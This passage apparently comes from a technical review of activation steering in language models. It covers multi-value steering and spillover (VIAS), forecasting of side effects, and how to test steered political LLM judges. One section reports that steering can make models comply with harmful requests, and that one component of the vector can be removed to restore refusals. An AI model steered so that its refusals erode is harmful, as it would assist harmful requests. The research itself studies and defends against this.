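*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on written answers to questions about climate change. The researchers built vectors for four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. Each vector was the mean difference between activations under a persona prompt emphasising the value and under a neutral prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors built by this and similar methods had pairwise dot products of 0.70 to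 0.85. The weights of trained probes had dot products below 0.20, but the researchers found them less useful for steering.

Llama-3.2-3B was steered toward one of four values at a time on 200 questions. A language-model judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The score for that value is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the steered answer, so 50% means no change. The net steering effect is the target value's score minus the average score for the other three.

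Without the correction, steered answers won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other values, a net effect of 5.9 points, allowing for rounding. With it, they won 56.8% and 42.9%, a net effect of 14.0 points. The correction also increased the net effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though only from 1.0 to 3.4 points in the larger Llama model.

Before the correction, the other values were at 49.4%, almost unchanged on average, since 50% means no change. Afterwards they fell to 42.9%, so the answers emphasised them less than unsteered answers did. Pan and colleagues interpret the improvement as a reduction in spillover, but these percentages suggest otherwise. The drop counts as success under the net effect measure, but a developer who wants the other values to stay the same should count it as a side effect. A better measure would count deviations from 50% in both directions,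 separately for each value, because an average of 50% can also hide one value rising while another falls.

An instruction to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from that of the corrected vectors. Using the instruction and the vectors together had a net effect of 27.7 points, again larger than that of either method alone.

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, changed the examples used to compute the vectors instead of the formula. They worked with 21 workplace values, such as confidentiality and innovation, several of which usually apply to the same situation. When they contrasted responses that follow all the relevant values with responses that violate all of them, the vectors for different values were nearly identical (average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94) and mostly represented compliance in general.

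Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) uses two responses to the same situation. The prompt for the first response lists all the relevant values, and the prompt for the second leaves one out. A language-model judge checks that only the first response complies with the omitted value and that both comply with at least half of the others. Between 384 and 803 of roughly 2,965 pairs per model passed. The average absolute cosine similarity fell to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

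The researchers then combined the vectors into one and used it to steer the models' written advice on 800 situations. The table shows the percentage of situations in which the advice complied with every relevant value.

| Model | No steering or values prompt | Values prompt | VIAS | VIAS and values prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 67.4 | 62.4 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
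| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 72.6 |

The combination did best in all three models, although its lead over the prompt wasn't statistically significant in Qwen or Mistral.

In a separate test, they steered toward one value at a time and divided the change in that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio well above 1 would show that values could be controlled independently. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, steering toward a value made the advice comply with it less often on average, even though the vectors hardly overlapped.

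### Why overlap is a poor forecast

The dot product describes the effect at the layer where the steering vector is added. Later layers can create side effects between vectors that don't overlap, or suppress them between vectors that do. To measure how much this matters, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered each of three open models toward about 50 behaviours and had a separate model score the written responses from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

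Steering caused side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects.

Side effects often occur in only one direction, or have opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The dot product of two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. A large overlap between a judge's tradition and authority vectors is a reason to check for spillover, but a small overlap doesn't rule it out.

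Ong and colleagues also found that about 64% of the variation in side effects fell along a single dimension, from elaborate responses, with more explanation and initiative, to terse ones. If a political vector has a similar effect on a judge's evaluations, it might change how much the judge rewards long answers. A developer could test this with pairs of answers that differ in length but not in political content.

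### Separating a safety cost from the intended effect

Steering a model toward traits that seem harmless can also make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026) found in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that much of this side effect came from one component of the steering vector, which they could remove without losing the intended effect.

The researchers searched for a direction whose removal would restore the model's usual refusals. They required the steered behaviour to stay close to the original and the model not to start refusing harmless requests. In three models, the revised vectors' behavioural effect averaged 88%, 105% and 113% of the original. Compliance with harmful requests returned to roughly the unsteered level or below, and refusals of harmless requests increased little. Both requirements were necessary, because without them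 the search found vectors that made the model refuse nearly everything.

These experiments measured written responses, but the same approach might work for judges. A developer could search for a component of a political vector whose removal restores accuracy on factual pairs without changing verdicts on policy pairs. This would fail if the same component caused both effects. No one appears to have published a test of this approach on a political judge.

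### What a quality test should hold fixed

A quality test should include factual questions whose accurate answer sometimes supports the assigned perspective and sometimes opposes it. For each question, the developer can write a conservative and a progressive answer, each in an accurate version and a version with one error. The errors should be easy to check, such as a wrong date or a misquoted figure, because partisans dispute many other facts. The judge then picks the more accurate of two answers. A conservative judge should choose an accurate progressive answer over an inaccurate conservative one. Without such pairs, a vector that always favours the conservative side could look harmless, just as the vectors against self-preference looked nearly perfect when tested only on biased verdicts. The same design works for relevance, using answers that miss the question, and for clarity, using answers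 whose sentences are out of order.

When the judge chooses an inaccurate conservative answer, it may have favoured the politics or just missed the error. A version of Roytburg and colleagues' control can separate these explanations. Suppose a steered judge prefers an inaccurate conservative answer to an accurate one 30% of the time, and prefers a progressive answer with the same error to that accurate one 25% of the time. Only the 5-point difference suggests a political effect. Comparing these rates with the unsteered judge's on the same pairs would show whether steering caused that difference and whether it made the judge miss more errors overall.

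On neutral items, steering should preserve the differences between scores as well as the ranking. In the example with scores of 4, 7 and 10, the better answer still had the higher average at a steering strength of 4, so a rank correlation of average scores would show no damage. But the difference had shrunk from 2.25 to 0.19, and the judge would usually give both answers a 10. The developer should also report the average difference and the number of ties, with random vectors as a control.

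The judge must also keep producing valid output, meaning a verdict in the requested format and within the scale. Xu and colleagues required this in at least 93% of cases, but an overall percentage isn't enough if invalid outputs occur mainly on one side. If a judge returns no readable score for 7% of answers and most of those answers are progressive, excluding them would bias the results. The developer should count invalid outputs separately for each side and for neutral items. If the judge writes reasons before its score, the developer should check those too, because a valid score can follow several lines of repeated or irrelevant text.
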